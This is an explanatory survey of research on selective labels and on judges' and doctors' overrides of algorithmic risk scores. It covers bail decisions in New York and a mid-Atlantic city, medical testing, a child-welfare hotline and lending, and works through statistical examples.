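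Suppose two judges each hear 1,000 randomly assigned cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 150 miss court, and the strict judge releases 700, of whom 98 miss court. To test the algorithm without guessing any outcomes, a researcher takes the lenient judge's 900 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and simulates detaining the 200 with the highest scores. If 70 of those 200 had missed court, the algorithm would match the strict judge's release rate with 80 defendants missing court instead of 98.

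Contraction requires that cases be assigned to judges at random, or nearly so, and that one sufficiently lenient judge has decided enough of them. If the most lenient judge releases half of the defendants they see, the method cannot evaluate an algorithm that would release 60%.

A subtler limit is that the calculation keeps the lenient judge's 100 detainees detained, although the algorithm might have released some of them. It therefore evaluates the judge's first 100 detentions, which may reflect good private information, together with the algorithm's next 200. The result approximates the algorithm's own performance only if the algorithm would also have detained most of the first 100.

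Researchers can also compare judges who release different shares of defendants and extend the trend to estimate how many defendants would miss court if everyone were released. Suppose that in the lodging example other judges also release everyone with lodging but differ in how many others they release. Among the people released, 13.3% miss court when a judge releases 600 of the 1,000, 17.5% when a judge releases 800, and 18.9% when a judge releases 900. A straight line through the last two points reaches 20.3% at full release, close to the true 20%. The estimate assumes that the trend continues. In a real court, the last few defendants may face murder charges for which no judge has released anyone. In New York City's bail data, such corrections have made an algorithm's predictions more accurate. They also allow economists to measure racial discrimination by an algorithm, which can occur even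 when its data omit race.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

A researcher can calculate the best and worst cases without assuming anything about detained defendants. In the two-group example, the 400 detained people might all have appeared in court or all have missed it, so the algorithm's total lies between 112 and 512 missed dates. The judge's total of 176 is inside that range, so the researcher cannot tell from the data whether the algorithm or the judge is better.

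Data from lenient judges can make such bounds narrow enough to be useful. Suppose a colleague with randomly assigned cases released 900 of 1,000 defendants from the first group, and 170 missed court. Releasing all 1,000 would then lead to between 170 and 270 missed court dates. Adding the 32 from the second group gives the algorithm at least 202, which is more than the judge's 176. The researcher can therefore prove that the algorithm's apparent advantage was false without knowing about lodging.

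Sensitivity analysis measures how strong an unobserved variable would have to be to reverse a result. The algorithm's estimated total of 165 assumes that the 400 detained people had the same 13.3% risk as the released ones. The total would rise to the judge's 176 if the detained people's risk were 16%, only 1.2 times as high. A judge with modest private information could produce that difference, so the result is unreliable. It would be much more credible if reversing it required the detained people to be five times as risky as the released ones.

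The traditional method requires the researcher to assume in advance how strongly an unobserved variable affects the decision and the outcome. For example, the researcher might assume that it doubles both a defendant's odds of detention and the odds of a missed hearing. Doubling the odds raises a 13.3% risk to 23.5%, and tripling them raises it to 31.6%. The method gives a range of results for each assumed strength, but the researcher cannot tell from the data which strength is right.

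Jung and colleagues replaced the fixed choices with a Bayesian model. It gives each defendant one hidden number that raises both the chance that the judge sets bail and the chance of a missed hearing. The model begins with loose assumptions about the size of these effects and drops the combinations that fit the recorded decisions and outcomes badly. In the artificial data, where the researchers knew the true results of the policies they tested, the model's 95% ranges contained those results, while ranges from the traditional method often did not.

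Jung and colleagues then applied the model to the real outcomes of nonviolent cases handled by a large urban prosecutor's office between 2010 and 2015. Judges released 69% of defendants on their own recognizance and set bail for the rest, and 13% of all defendants missed court. For policies that released nearly everyone, ordinary estimates were too optimistic, as in the lodging example. The ranges also grew wider as policies moved further from the judges' existing practice. Even after the adjustment, some policies released more people than the judges did and had fewer missed hearings. That conclusion depends on the form of the model, and they acknowledge that data cannot test assumptions about unmeasured variables.

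### Judges and an algorithm in New York City

The best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm is a 2017 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues. They used New York City arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, including about 758,000 cases in which a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) explains that judges there base this decision on whether the defendant would fail to appear in court. Judges released about 74% of defendants, and those released missed court in about 15% of cases.

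The algorithm used boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees one after another, fits each to the errors of those before it, and adds up their predictions. The algorithm's inputs, such as the current charge and the criminal record, were all available to the judge at the hearing and did not include race.

Some of the evidence does not depend on guesses about detained defendants. Judges released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm rated in the riskiest 1%, and about 56% of those released missed court. Judges' private information does not easily explain this. Even if they used it to release the safer half of the group, most of the people they released still missed court.

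Kleinberg and colleagues then used contraction. Cases reached New York judges more or less at random within a courthouse and period, so the researchers could start with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released. Stricter judges detained additional defendants from across the whole range of predicted risk, not just the riskiest. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking instead, they could have prevented as many missed hearings with about half as many additional detentions.

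The main results come from a simulation in which the algorithm decides every case. It reduced crime by up to 24.7% at the judges' jailing rate, or jailing by up to 41.9% at the judges' crime rate. "Crime" here mainly means failure to appear, the outcome that New York law required judges to consider. The simulation released many people whom judges had detained, so the researchers had to estimate how these people would behave from released defendants with similar records. The same step produced a false advantage in the two-group example, so the researchers also tested the results under the assumption that detained people were riskier than their records suggested. The gains shrank but remained substantial even under large adjustments.

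The contraction result is more reliable than the simulation because it uses observed outcomes, but it supports a narrower claim, that strict judges could choose their extra detentions better. The simulation's 41.9% figure depends on the algorithm releasing many people whom judges detained, the group for which the data are weakest.

To test whether omitted payoffs explained the judges' apparent mistakes, Kleinberg and colleagues checked other outcomes and found that the algorithm's choices also reduced rearrests, including those for violent crimes. When they required the algorithm to jail no larger a share of Black and Hispanic defendants than the judges did, most of the gain remained. These results make omitted payoffs a much less likely explanation, but the checks cannot cover aims that the data do not record, such as keeping a parent at home.

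In another test, the researchers used only recorded facts to train a model to predict whether a typical judge would release each defendant. Following these predictions led to better results than the judges' actual decisions, even though the judges also had information that was not recorded. This suggests that whatever else influenced the judges added more noise than useful knowledge.

The simulation gives an upper estimate of what a court could gain, because it assumes that the algorithm makes the final decision in every case. Most courts also use much simpler tools than boosted trees, though this may not matter much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods as mixed. They suggest that this may be because criminal records contain only a few kinds of facts, while machine learning gains most from rich data such as text or images.

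### Testing for mistakes without knowing what judges see

Kleinberg and colleagues had to argue separately that neither private information nor omitted payoffs explained judges' decisions. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, used the same New York data to ask the more cautious question of whether any private information, combined with any consistent view of the harms, could justify a judge's decisions.

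Suppose a judge correctly estimates each defendant's risk from the record and everything seen in court, and detains people above some cut-off. A researcher who knows neither what the judge saw in court nor the cut-off can still infer that everyone released has a risk below the cut-off and everyone detained has a risk above it. If the same cut-off applies to two groups, the people released from one group cannot be riskier on average than the people detained from the other.

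We can't observe how many detained people would have missed court, but other judges' decisions can put an upper limit on the number. Suppose 45% of the people a judge releases from group A miss court. The judge also hears 100 cases from group B and releases 70 people, of whom seven miss court. A more lenient judge, with randomly assigned cases, releases 95 out of 100 people from group B, and ten miss court. If the five people the lenient judge detained would all have missed court too, the total for group B would be 15 in 100. Subtracting the seven people who missed court after the first judge released them leaves at most eight of the 30 that judge detained, or 27%. The first judge therefore released people from group A with an average risk of 45% and detained people from group B with an average risk of at most 27%. Whatever the judge learned in the courtroom, a judge who predicted risk accurately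 and applied a single cut-off to everyone could not have made these decisions.

The judge might use different cut-offs for the two groups, perhaps because group B faces more serious charges. The test therefore requires an assumption about which characteristics can affect a judge's view of the harms and which can affect only the prediction. Rambachan repeated the test under several such assumptions. New York assigns judges to courtrooms by shift, which, as The Jerusalem Post reports, makes the match between judge and defendant close to random.

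Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes an estimate that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes about defendants' risk. Rambachan tested the 25 judges with the most cases, so 20% is five judges. The estimate is a minimum because a judge passes the test whenever some possible private information could explain their decisions, so a judge who predicts badly may still pass.

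Rambachan's results were less favourable to automation than those of the New York simulation. He compared the judges who failed the test with algorithmic rules under different assumptions about the relative harm of needless detention and missed court appearances. Full automation did better than the judges under some assumptions and worse under others. The judges' clearest mistakes concerned defendants with very high or very low predicted risk, and a rule that replaced their decisions only in those cases did at least as well as the judges under every assumption. The judges' private information may have been useful for defendants in the middle of the risk range.

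### Random assignment of the score

A court can avoid much of the problem by collecting new data. The journal commentary *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* discusses a method that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in 2025. In the simplest version, a court randomly selects the cases in which the judge sees the algorithm's recommendation. The judge makes every decision, and researchers compare judges' decisions with and without the recommendation.

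Judges' decisions with and without the recommendation can be compared even though half of the outcomes may still be missing. Suppose judges without the recommendation release 600 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 80 miss court and 520 appear. Judges with it release 600 of another 1,000, of whom 70 miss court and 530 appear. Random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike apart from chance, so about the same number in each would appear if released. The judges with the recommendation released ten more of these people, so they needlessly detained about ten fewer, and we can work this out without knowing how many people were needlessly detained in total.

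This method works if the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It gives a definite comparison between judges who have the recommendation and judges who do not. It gives only bounds for an algorithm acting alone, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges in both groups detained.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their 2026 review that comparisons between algorithms and judges give mixed results. Experiments can give people and algorithms the same cases, but they remove much of what a judge sees in a courtroom. In studies of real courts, judges have that information, but some outcomes are missing. A confident ranking of judges and algorithms therefore depends on which weakness a reader considers less serious.

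### Patients whom doctors do not test

In emergency departments, doctors decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. An algorithm that predicts the test results can learn only from patients who were tested. Untested patients may differ from them in ways the records don't show, such as how ill they look or how much pain they are in.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, trained an algorithm on tested patients and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions. Results were available for patients whom doctors tested despite a low predicted risk, and these tests rarely found anything that led to useful treatment. Decisions not to test patients with a high predicted risk were harder to judge, because the doctor might have overlooked the danger or had a good reason not to test.

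Untested patients have no test result, so the researchers followed them after they left the emergency department and counted heart attacks, deaths and other serious events. Those at high risk had these events often enough to suggest that doctors should have tested many of them. The researchers also compared shifts, because some emergency teams order more tests than others and patients do not choose which team is working. High-risk patients had better outcomes on shifts that tested more, while low-risk patients gained little. Doctors were therefore testing too many people and missing others who needed a test. A simple incentive to order more or fewer tests would not explain both errors.

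Hospitals can do this because patients' later health provides a second source of evidence. This evidence is imperfect because a heart attack may go undiagnosed and a later death may have another cause. Courts have no comparable evidence for detained defendants, who can't miss a hearing in the way released defendants can.

Outside statistics can also help. Garg and colleagues use the known frequency of a disease in the population to limit what a model may infer about untested patients. In the lodging example, if a court knew that 20% of all 1,000 defendants would miss court if released, it could subtract the 80 observed cases from 200 and conclude that the 400 detained people had an average risk of 30%. Health surveys and cancer registries can supply such a figure for some diseases. Courts have no equivalent, because no one has released every defendant and counted how many missed court.

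Methods that rely on differences between decision makers fail when the experts agree. If no doctor ever tests a certain kind of patient, the data contain no outcomes for those patients. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, propose learning from the agreement. They studied a child-abuse hotline, where staff decide which calls require a home visit. They train a model to predict the staff's decisions, then check whether each confident prediction depends on many staff members or only a few. Where many agree, the algorithm learns from their decision. Elsewhere it learns from the recorded outcome, which was whether the child later went into foster care.

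This improved the algorithm's precision on cases that staff treated as high-risk but that the foster-care outcome did not fully capture. The method assumes that experts who agree are right. If they share a prejudice, the algorithm will learn it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that the recorded data alone cannot distinguish shared prejudice from correct judgment.

### Treatment that hides the risk

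Even when a hospital records a patient's outcome, that outcome may be misleading because treatment has changed it. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a project that used data on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die. Doctors hoped to treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others. A model trained on these data predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma.

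Hospitals knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment was so effective that these patients died less often than those without asthma. A model trained on these records to help decide who needed care therefore rated asthma patients as low risk. A hospital that followed the model would have sent them home because earlier asthma patients had survived in intensive care.

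This dataset records whether each patient died or survived, but not how asthma patients would have fared without intensive care. Nearly all of them received prompt treatment, so the records contain few examples of the alternative. A more accurate algorithm would reproduce the misleading pattern more closely. In the original project, neural networks predicted deaths better than a simpler model, but the researchers considered them too risky to use. They had found the asthma rule only because a different model, whose rules they could read, had learned it, and they could not tell what similar rules the networks contained.

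Caruana and colleagues later built a model that shows each fact's contribution as a graph, so that a doctor can find the asthma effect and remove it. This works only if someone recognises the effect as wrong. A doctor will notice that asthma seems to protect people, but may not notice a risk that appears as 20% when it should be 30%.

Setting bail also hides how defendants would have behaved if released without it. In the cases that Jung and colleagues studied, 15% of defendants released on their own recognizance missed court, compared with 9% of those for whom the judge set bail. Bail itself may explain the difference, because some defendants in the second group stood to lose money if they missed a hearing, and others could not pay and were in jail. An algorithm that pooled the two groups and ignored bail would underestimate the risk of releasing people like those in the second group.

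A successful warning score can distort the data later used to retrain it. Suppose 40 out of 100 patients with a certain pattern of vital signs would deteriorate without help. The score flags these patients, nurses respond, and only 20 deteriorate. When the hospital retrains the algorithm on its new records, it estimates the risk at 20%. If the cut-off for an alert is 30%, the software would stop alerting staff to these patients, and without the nurses' response their rate of deterioration would return to 40%.

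## Whether human overrides add information or error

A judge who releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining may know something useful that the algorithm was never given, may have misread the defendant, or may accept more risk than the officials who chose the cut-off. The override looks the same in court records in all three cases.

Defendants' later outcomes can't show on their own whether overrides were mistakes. In one American city, 29% of the defendants whom judges released against a recommendation to detain later missed court or were arrested again, compared with 14% of those whom judges released as recommended. On average, these overrides were mistakes if the right cut-off for detention is a 20% risk, but not if it is 40%.

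*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) compares each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate, which sets aside the disagreement about acceptable risk.

### The same-release-rate comparison

Suppose an algorithm ranks 1,000 defendants by risk. If a court released the 700 with the lowest scores, 70 of them would miss court. If it released 800, 96 would, and if it released 900, 126 would. Officials have set the cut-off so that the algorithm recommends releasing 800, 12% of whom would miss court. Three judges then each hear 1,000 similar defendants.

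| | Released | Missed court | Judge's rate | Algorithm's rate at the same release rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 900 | 126 | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| Judge B | 700 | 84 | 12% | 10% | +2 points |
| Judge C | 900 | 108 | 12% | 14% | −2 points |

Only Judge C's overrides improve on the algorithm's predictions. Judge A's results look worse than the recommendations only because she releases more people. The algorithm would have had the same failures if officials had set it to release 900. Judge B has the same 12% failure rate as the recommendations but jails 100 more people. With that many extra detentions, the algorithm could have lowered the rate to 10%. Judge C also has a 12% failure rate, but releases 100 more people than the algorithm recommends.

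Let *M*ⱼ be the share of judge *j*'s released defendants who go on to miss court or commit some other misconduct. Let *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ be the share under the algorithm when its cut-off *s* gives it the same release rate as judge *j*. The measure is

Δⱼ = *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎.

A positive difference means the judge's discretion makes decisions less accurate. A judge who ranks defendants by risk in the same order as the algorithm, and only uses a different cutoff, has a difference of zero.

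The comparison assumes that a judge releases people in order of how risky they seem. Fear of blame could lead judges to depart from that order. Albright (2025), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations made judges 30% to 40% more likely to choose lenient bail in borderline cases. She suggests that a mistake is less damaging to a judge who followed a recommendation. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the algorithm recommended leniency, and detains a safer one because it did not, will look like a poor predictor even if the judge's own risk estimates are accurate.

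Selective labels are a further obstacle. Angelova and her co-authors estimate the missing outcomes of detained defendants by comparing judges with different release rates, who receive cases more or less at random within a shift, and extending the trend to a judge who releases everyone. They do this separately for defendants with scores at or below each of nine cut-offs. Some judges release every defendant with a low score, so the trend needs little extending for that group.

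### Overrides by 62 judges

The study covers 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in a large mid-Atlantic city. The detailed figures here come from the working paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023). The abstract of the *Review of Economic Studies* version repeats the main result, that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm and 10% do better, but gives no average effect.

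The city built its own points-based tool, which gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of a missed hearing and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention only for a new-arrest score of 6. Each judge received a report with the scores, the facts behind them and other material the algorithm did not use, such as a detailed description of the charge, whether the defendant was homeless and any warnings from a pretrial officer. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which was held by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The law allowed them to consider only the risk of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest before the case ended, which in principle excludes most omitted payoffs.

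| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge released | Judge detained | Share overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 28,208 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Detain | 3,142 | 2,721 | 54% |

Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations. They used more of these overrides to jail people than to release them, even though they rejected a far larger share of the recommendations to detain than of the recommendations to release.

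At the judges' existing release rates, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm. The standard error is 0.5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The actual misconduct rate was about 16%, so the difference is about 15% of that rate. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating the decisions would prevent about 300 offences or missed hearings a year without increasing the number of people jailed.

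They also estimate that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm, compared with 76% in the raw figures. Many judges had too few cases for a reliable rate, so the researchers pulled the uncertain rates towards the average. This raised the estimate because the average judge does worse than the algorithm. The correction assumes that the judges' true differences from the algorithm follow a bell curve. A more flexible method gave 92%.

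The most quoted finding is that nearly 70% of judges do no better than chance. Chance here means a lottery that releases defendants at the judge's own release rate, regardless of what is in their files. This is a lower standard than following the algorithm and overriding it at random, since random overrides would still leave most of the algorithm's decisions in place.

The comparison with the algorithm holds up much better than the comparison with the lottery when the researchers use a different outcome, group of defendants or method.

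| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Felony cases | 78% | 14% |
| Cases without a felony | 81% | 80% |
| Curved instead of straight extrapolation | 98% | 92% |

The lottery result is fragile because it depends on an estimate of the misconduct rate if the court released everyone. That estimate is 14.7%, with a standard error of 1 point. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. For both misconduct rates to be right, only about 9% of detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, which would mean that judges detained people who were safer on average than those they released. That is possible, but if the true rate for everyone were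 16%, the average judge would do about as well as the lottery.

The same estimate implies that the city could release every defendant and have a lower misconduct rate than it had under its judges. On these figures, however, the number of people who commit misconduct would rise from about 4,980 among those the judges released to about 5,560, which is 14.7% of all 37,855 defendants.

Different aims do not seem to explain the judges' poor results. When the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Judges also do not appear to have traded accuracy for racial equality, since about two thirds had larger gaps than the algorithm between white and non-white defendants of equal risk, and the more accurate judges tended to have smaller gaps. The analysis would still count a judge as inaccurate for breaking the rules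 to keep a parent at home, although results were similar across defendants of different ages, races and levels of education.

A more sophisticated algorithm would have outperformed the judges by only slightly more than the city's points system did. Boosted trees given the same inputs reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points and did better than 95% of judges.

### What separates the better judges

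To find out why some judges do better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into a stronger group of 19 and a weaker group of 43. The stronger group includes every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm is below 90%. Because this requirement is loose, the group is larger than 10% of the judges, and some members probably do worse than the algorithm. Overall, the stronger group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points lower than the algorithm's, while the weaker group's was 3.5 points higher.

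The two groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used. Among defendants with the same score, for example, the stronger group was 13 percentage points less likely to release those on probation or parole, and the weaker group was 15 points less likely. So the difference between the groups presumably comes from how they use information the algorithm did not use.

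The researchers tested this as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York, by training a model to predict judges' decisions from the recorded inputs alone. If both groups of judges had followed their usual habits, as predicted by the model, their results would have been nearly identical and slightly worse than the algorithm's. Departures from these habits lowered the stronger group's misconduct rate by 1.7 percentage points and raised the weaker group's by 2.8.

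In the model *g*(*X*, *U*, noise), both groups handle *X* the same way. The stronger judges appear to gain from *U*, while in the weaker group noise outweighs whatever the judges learn from it. Some of the difference between the groups must be luck, because the researchers used the same cases to sort the judges and to compare them. A judge whose released defendants happened to behave well was more likely to end up in the stronger group.

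The pretrial reports show the private information more directly, because the researchers could read what the judges had read. Among otherwise similar defendants, an out-of-state address reduced the chance of release by 9 percentage points with the weaker group of judges and 3 with the stronger group. Angelova and colleagues found that such an address barely predicted misconduct. A violent charge against an adult did predict it, and the stronger judges responded more to that charge than the weaker judges did.

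These facts explain only a small part of the gap. Adding them to the model of the weaker judges' habits raised the predictable part of those judges' 3.5-point disadvantage from 0.7 to about 1 point, a change well within the margin of error. The facts explained none of the stronger group's advantage. This is puzzling because the judges mostly decided from the same reports. They may have used details that the researchers did not code, such as the particulars of the alleged offence, or combined the facts in ways the model missed. The evidence that the groups differ in something outside the algorithm is stronger than the evidence about what that something is.

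The stronger judges also set different conditions of release. With the risk score held constant, they were 10 points less likely to set money bail. They were 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, 7 points more likely to forbid contact with a victim or another person, and 13 points more likely to order supervision. A judge needs private information to choose these conditions well, because neither the algorithm nor the report covers a defendant's finances.

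The stronger judges may not be better at prediction. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will have a lower misconduct rate even with no special insight into who is risky. The judge's discretion would still be valuable, because it led to a better intervention. A court could then gain as much by adding treatment to the algorithm's recommendations as by letting the judge override them.

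### How an unrelated case affects later decisions

The clearest example of noise is in decisions judges made just after hearing about a violent crime. Occasionally a defendant already on pretrial release comes before the court again, charged with a killing, a rape or another serious violent offence. The judge at that hearing is usually not the one who released the defendant, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant.

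Release rates nevertheless fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the judge's next four shifts, then returned to normal. The decline was 5.6 points in the weaker group, while the stronger group's rate barely changed. Non-white defendants accounted for almost all of the decline. Their release rate dropped by 10 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants. The algorithm had recommended releasing most of the additional people detained.

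If the judges had learned something from the violent case, the misconduct rate among the people they continued to release should have fallen. It fell by only 0.1 points, but the margin of error is about 5 points either way, so a real improvement is possible. The judges' quick return to normal is better evidence that they were overreacting, because a lesson about risk should last longer than a few shifts. The evidence that the stronger judges are unaffected is only suggestive, since a difference this large between the groups would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

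### What the judges said they consider

Between May 2021 and January 2022, Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges to rate the importance of 19 factors, including the charge, the criminal record, race, mental health and financial resources, on a scale from 1 to 5. They reached 40 of the 62 judges in the study, and 28 completed the questions.

The stronger judges gave more weight than the others to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. On an index of such personal circumstances, they were 16 points more likely to give a factor above-average importance, and they were 19 points less likely to do so for race and gender. Both groups gave about the same weight to the charge and the criminal record.

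With 28 answers, these differences are barely distinguishable from chance. The 95% range runs from roughly 0 to 32 points for personal circumstances, and it just includes zero for race and gender. The question was also about when to require money bail, which is narrower than when to override the algorithm. Judges may have described how they think they ought to decide rather than how they actually do. They also answered at least a year after the last case in the study.

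The answers fit the court records in one respect, since judges who said they considered a defendant's finances belonged to the group that set money bail less often. A judge who sets bail without asking about finances may detain a safe defendant who is poor and free a dangerous one who can afford bail. The weaker judges' results looked worst among defendants released on money bail, but the difference from other releases was small enough to be due to chance.

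Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts train judges to disregard race and to ask about money before setting bail, and that courts tell judges how the people they released behaved afterward. These proposals are sensible, but nobody has shown that weaker judges who adopt the stronger judges' stated priorities will get the same results.

### When an inaccurate decision contains information

The bail study measures whether judges' actual overrides improve decisions. A person whose overrides don't improve decisions can still know something the algorithm could use. Alur and colleagues look for such knowledge by grouping patients whom their models cannot distinguish.

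Suppose every available model gives 100 emergency patients the same risk score, and 20 of them will have a serious complication. A doctor admits 50 patients, 16 of whom have a complication, and sends home the other 50, four of whom do. The doctor made the right choice for 62 patients, counting the 16 admitted with complications and the 46 sent home without. A rule that sent everyone home would be right for 80, so the doctor does much worse by this measure.

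Every model would predict a 20% risk for all 100 patients, but the risk is 32% among those the doctor admitted and 8% among the others. The doctor can see something the models miss, but overreacts to it. An algorithm that used the doctor's opinion as one more input, and predicted 32% or 8%, would reduce the average squared error by about 9%. Removing the doctor would lose this information, but letting the doctor overrule the score in every case would give the doctor's opinion too much weight.

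Alur and colleagues based the comparison on 3,617 patients with digestive bleeding who came to the emergency departments of one academic hospital system, and set aside a fifth of them to check the results. The usual advice is to consider admission once the Glasgow-Blatchford Score reaches 2. Doctors' decisions predicted complications among patients just above and just below that cut-off, where a second opinion is most likely to change what happens. They were also informative at scores from 6 to 11, where the score alone would favour admission.

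Testing each of the 669 groups of patients with identical inputs separately would produce about 33 positive results by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold. Pooling the patients into seven groups avoids this and lets a hospital decide for each group whether to ask for a doctor's opinion. These doctors had examined their patients, whereas the judges in the bail study had mostly read a report.

The pooling method shares a weakness with the bail study, since it assumes that the doctor's decision does not change the outcome being predicted. Hospital staff may notice more complications in patients they admit than in those they send home, which would make the decisions to admit look better informed than they were. Successful treatment would have the opposite effect.

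### Catching a faulty score

An override can also be useful when the person has no private information, because the algorithm may have the wrong facts. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Workers at a child-abuse hotline saw a risk score for each call and decided whether the agency should investigate. A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores, so the researchers could compare how workers responded to correct and incorrect scores.

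The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They did not know about the fault, so they must have noticed that the score did not fit the case. Either the caller's account or the family's records, which they could look up, could have alerted them.

The hotline research is some of the best evidence in favour of keeping a person in charge, because the fault in the scores was an accident and the workers were doing their ordinary jobs. But it covers a particular kind of error, and a worker who can tell that a score is badly miscalculated may be unable to improve on one that is working properly. In an earlier draft of the bail study, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) also note that the hotline research does not measure how much the overrides changed the accuracy of decisions, or how much workers differed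 from one another.

### Discretion in lending, hiring and medicine

Lending allows a more direct experiment, because a firm can give discretion to some lenders but not others. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) reports such an experiment with companies that sell to other businesses on credit. All of them used an automated credit model, and a randomly chosen group could also adjust the model's assessment with a slider. The researchers reported that this discretion improved lending outcomes. Suppliers often deal with the same customers for years and may hear of trouble before it reaches a credit file, so they have a better source of private information than a judge has when reading about a stranger for a few minutes.

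Evidence from other occupations is less favourable to overrides. According to Angelova and colleagues, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) found that managers who often overruled a hiring test ended up with worse employees. Abaluck and colleagues (2021) studied doctors who departed from treatment guidelines for an irregular heartbeat, and found no measurable justification for most of the departures in how patients respond to treatment. Finkelstein and colleagues (2022) found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do. This may be because they know when a guideline doesn't apply, but the researchers cannot rule out that they are merely more confident.

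These studies are compatible because the people in them could learn different amounts about each case. Overrides look most useful where the person examined the patient, knew the customer or could check the file against a live account, and least useful where the person had little besides the algorithm's inputs and a few vivid details. No study has varied these conditions within one occupation, so this remains a pattern across a handful of cases.

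### Identifying skilled overriders in advance

If a tenth of judges improve on the algorithm, a court would want to know which ones before deciding whose overrides to allow. Angelova and colleagues found no reliable relationship between being in the stronger group and a judge's experience, sex, race, party, law degree or past work as a prosecutor. Unlike in the hiring study, how often judges overrode the algorithm did not predict their skill either, so a court could not identify its weaker judges by how often they override it.

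Judges who had been police officers were the exception. They were 25 points less likely to be in the stronger group, and their misconduct rates, relative to the algorithm's, were 2.5 points worse than other judges'. The researchers tested eight characteristics, so one chance finding is fairly likely. After they controlled for the other characteristics, the difference in misconduct rates persisted, but the difference in group membership became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

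A judge's past performance is a better guide. The researchers split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half and used the earlier half to predict the later one. When one judge's predicted misconduct rate, relative to the algorithm, was 1 point higher than another's, the actual difference in the later cases was 0.69 points on average. Skill therefore persists to some degree, but how much is unclear because the standard error is 0.27.

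A court would struggle to use this result to assess an individual judge. The average judge in the study released about 500 defendants in three and a half years. With a misconduct rate of 16%, chance alone gives a judge's measured rate a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than the stronger group's average advantage of 1.5 points. A court would need outcomes for about 2,400 released defendants to distinguish an advantage of that size from luck with 95% confidence, and the average judge would take more than 16 years to release that many.

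Hospitals and lenders may be able to do this sooner, because they often learn the result within days or months and some of their staff make thousands of similar decisions. In 2026, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi still listed as an open research question how judges' individual characteristics affect their response to algorithmic advice.

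## How a score changes the judgement of the person who reads it

The judges in the bail study had the algorithm's score in front of them when they decided, as most people who use such tools do, and did not make their own predictions first. A score gives its reader information, some of which the reader may already have taken into account. If a recommendation comes with the score, it can change how serious the consequences of a mistake are for the person who makes it. Readers may also trust the score more or less than it deserves. A judge who becomes more lenient after a court adopts a score may therefore be predicting better, or may only feel safer being lenient.

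### How to combine a score with other evidence

The correct way to combine a score with other evidence is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 20% risk corresponds to odds of 0.25. Each piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is among people who will have the bad outcome than among people who won't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, is then

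odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 defendants would miss court. A judge finds a history of missed hearings for 60% of those 200 and 15% of the other 800, so the likelihood ratio is 60/15, or 4. Such a history multiplies a defendant's odds of missing court by 4, from 0.25 to 1, which raises the risk from 20% to 50%. Counting people gives the same answer, since 120 of the 200 have the history and so do 120 of the other 800.

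The judge sees that one of these defendants also has a high risk score, and high scores have a likelihood ratio of 4 too. If the score reflects entirely separate evidence, the odds rise to 4, a risk of 80%. But if the score is high only because of the missed hearings, all 240 people with that history have a high score, half of them would still miss court, and the risk is still 50%. A judge who multiplies the odds by 4 again counts the missed hearings twice. If this judge detains everyone whose risk seems to exceed 60%, all 240 will go to jail, including 120 who would have come to court.

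Double counting also makes low risks look too low. A clean record with a likelihood ratio of 1/4 reduces a 20% risk to about 6%. If the score already reflects the clean record and the judge counts it again, the judge will arrive at about 1.5%.

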